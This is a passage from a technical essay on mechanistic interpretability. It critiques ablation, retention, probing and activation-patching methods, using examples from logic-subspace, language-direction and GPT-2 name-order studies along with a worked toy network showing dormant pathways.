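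In the other controls, the effect carried over to invented words and new sentence patterns, so the subspace doesn't depend on particular vocabulary. The subspace isn't a general yes-or-no signal either, because the model could still choose between two options in the word-recall and colour tasks. But a verdict that means "this argument is valid" would pass all these tests, and it would generalise well because it is the same for every wording.

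Results on PrOntoQA, a harder deduction task, are inconclusive. The task is to judge whether a conclusion follows from a chain of statements such as "All cumps are plints". Both retention and ablation lowered performance on it, which would happen whether the two tasks shared some of the computation for logic or only a signal for "it follows". Qwen's accuracy on PrOntoQA was only 74% before any intervention.

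Every argument in the study came with the same instruction, to answer 1 for valid and 2 for invalid. Swapping the labels on the arguments themselves would show whether the subspace still works when the same verdict needs the opposite digit. A more direct test would flip the bit in the subspace for whether the fact affirms or denies, and leave the other bit unchanged. If later layers compare the two bits, this should turn modus ponens into denying the antecedent and flip the answer. Fitting a subspace to another two-choice task would also help. If one or two dimensions were enough there too, the low rank would be more informative about two-choice questions than about logic.

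### A failed decoder is not a successful deletion

Conclusions from ablation are valid only if the deletion worked. *Beyond Accuracy*, which removed language directions and retrained its probes, shows how checking the deletion with a probe trained beforehand can mislead. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained before ten directions were removed. Guessing among the eleven languages gives about 9%.

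| Directions removed | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | R1-Distill | GLM-Z1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the languages' average activations | 35.7% | 24.3% | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Highest-variance directions, fitted without language labels | 36.4% | 18.6% | 99.2% | 29.1% |
| Random | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Probes retrained after the removal scored 100.0% in all three models where the language had seemed largely gone based on the old probes. The old probes also failed when the removed directions came from a method that used no information about language, so their failure was not specific to language.

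A network's later layers are also a frozen decoder, since they aren't retrained after directions are removed. If the output changes, these layers depended on something in the removed directions, but the property may still be present elsewhere. An unchanged output is evidence that the network ignores the property, but only if a retrained probe can no longer find it. Otherwise, the later layers may be using a copy that survived the removal.

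The output can also change for a reason other than the one the researcher intended. *Beyond Accuracy* tested 37 versions of an edit meant to help Qwen2.5 reason by suppressing language-specific directions.

| Edit | Correct answers | Answers in the requested language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, half the usual strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
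| One direction, usual strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The model drifted into other languages under the edit that produced the most correct answers. Giving the worked examples in English, without editing the activations, also raised accuracy, by 1.8 points, and made the model answer in the wrong language far more often. The one-direction edit improved both measures together by 1.6 points, but the researchers chose and tested it on the same problems.

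Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the network sometimes compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. Removing something the network normally uses can therefore change the output only slightly.

### Zero, the average, or random directions

Removing a direction means setting the activation along it to some other value, and the choice of value can change the test's result. Suppose the activation along one direction is 9 for negative reviews and 11 for positive ones, and a later neuron unrelated to sentiment works only when this value is above 5. Setting the activation to 0 removes the sentiment information but also shuts off the neuron, and the damage would look like evidence that the network uses sentiment. Setting it to the average, 10, removes the sentiment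 information and leaves the neuron working.

Amnesic probing, the language study and the feature removal of Tiwari and colleagues all project to zero. This may help to explain why 86 of the 90 answers that flipped in one of Tiwari and colleagues' tests went from "True" to "False". They read this as the loss of evidence for "True", but subtracting features that are active on most statements would push most answers the same way, even if the features did not distinguish true statements from false ones. Replacing the features with their average strength would separate these explanations. Zeroing can also fail to single out the important parts of a model. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a test based on zeroing marked 668 of 768 subspaces in a small Mamba model as important.

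LEACE and minimal viable subspaces keep the average instead. This is safer, but the average in the example is 10, a value no real review has. Retention moves activity much further from normal, since it makes every token's vector identical except for one or two numbers. Poor performance could therefore result from the strange input alone, but good performance is harder to dismiss, because the later layers must still be getting the information they use from the numbers that remain.

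A random subspace of the same size controls for the number of directions removed, and it was essential for interpreting the 738 directions in BERT. It is a very weak control when only a few directions are removed. In the language study, 100 random directions contained 2.8% of the variation between translations in Qwen2.5, compared with 74.0% for 100 fitted ones, so removing the random ones barely changed anything. High-variance directions, or an edit matched for size, make a stricter control. Kean and Boix-Adsera report no random-subspace baseline. A subspace fitted to another task would be a more informative comparison, because two random directions would almost certainly fail to preserve logic, and removing them would do little harm.

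### Dormant pathways

A subspace can pass causal tests even though the network doesn't seem to use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers and then into an output:

h = (x, 0, x),  y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first hidden number varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. The third carries the input to the output.

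Patching along a direction v of length 1 moves only that part of the activation to its value in another run:

h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

When the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with an input of 5, patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected and dormant numbers, gives the activation (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The disconnected number differs between the two runs, and the patch writes half of that difference into the dormant number, which affects the output.

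Retention and ablation give misleading results in the same way. The table uses an input of 1 and replaces removed parts with zero, which is also their average if inputs are centred on zero.

| Direction | Output after patching from 5 | Output with only this direction retained | Output with this direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number (disconnected) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second number (dormant) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
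| Third number | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixture of the first and second | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The mixture gets the same results as the third number in every column, so a subspace can pass these tests for both sufficiency and necessity even if the network doesn't normally use it.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John go shopping and John hands some milk to someone, the right completion is "Mary". The researchers trained a single direction to carry the order of the two names and patched it between sentences with opposite orders. The first column of numbers below shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% it is reversed.

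| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in an MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the relevant attention heads cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

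Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a component that doesn't affect the layer's output, and patching the entire layer doesn't help. Such components are easy to find because the layer maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They apply the test from the second row to the third number of the small network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Changes along part of that direction also leave the output unchanged. With that part removed, the patch moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the genuine direction as well.

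That calculation depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length. If that part is rescaled to length 1, as in the original experiments, the patch moves the output all the way to 5. The same happens for the mixture, because the network's single output depends on only one direction of its hidden layer, and both remaining parts point along that direction. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden layer would make the mixture look like the genuine direction.

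The evidence from GPT-2 is also disputed. Wu and colleagues count a patch that flips 4% of answers as a failure to find anything, and they often see rates around 85% in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a signal, so a patch to one component that removes nearly half of the preference is significant even if it seldom flips the answer by itself. The two groups agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they flipped 70% of answers by patching the residual stream and 4% by patching the MLP layer.

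Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where an earlier component cannot send information around the patch. They also found no direction there that all the later layers ignore. Kean and Boix-Adsera's subspaces are in the residual stream, so a dormant pathway is less likely but still possible, because a direction may matter for other tasks and play no part in judging arguments. A further check would be to find which earlier components write to the logic subspace and which later ones read from it, as Makelov and colleagues did for their residual-stream direction.
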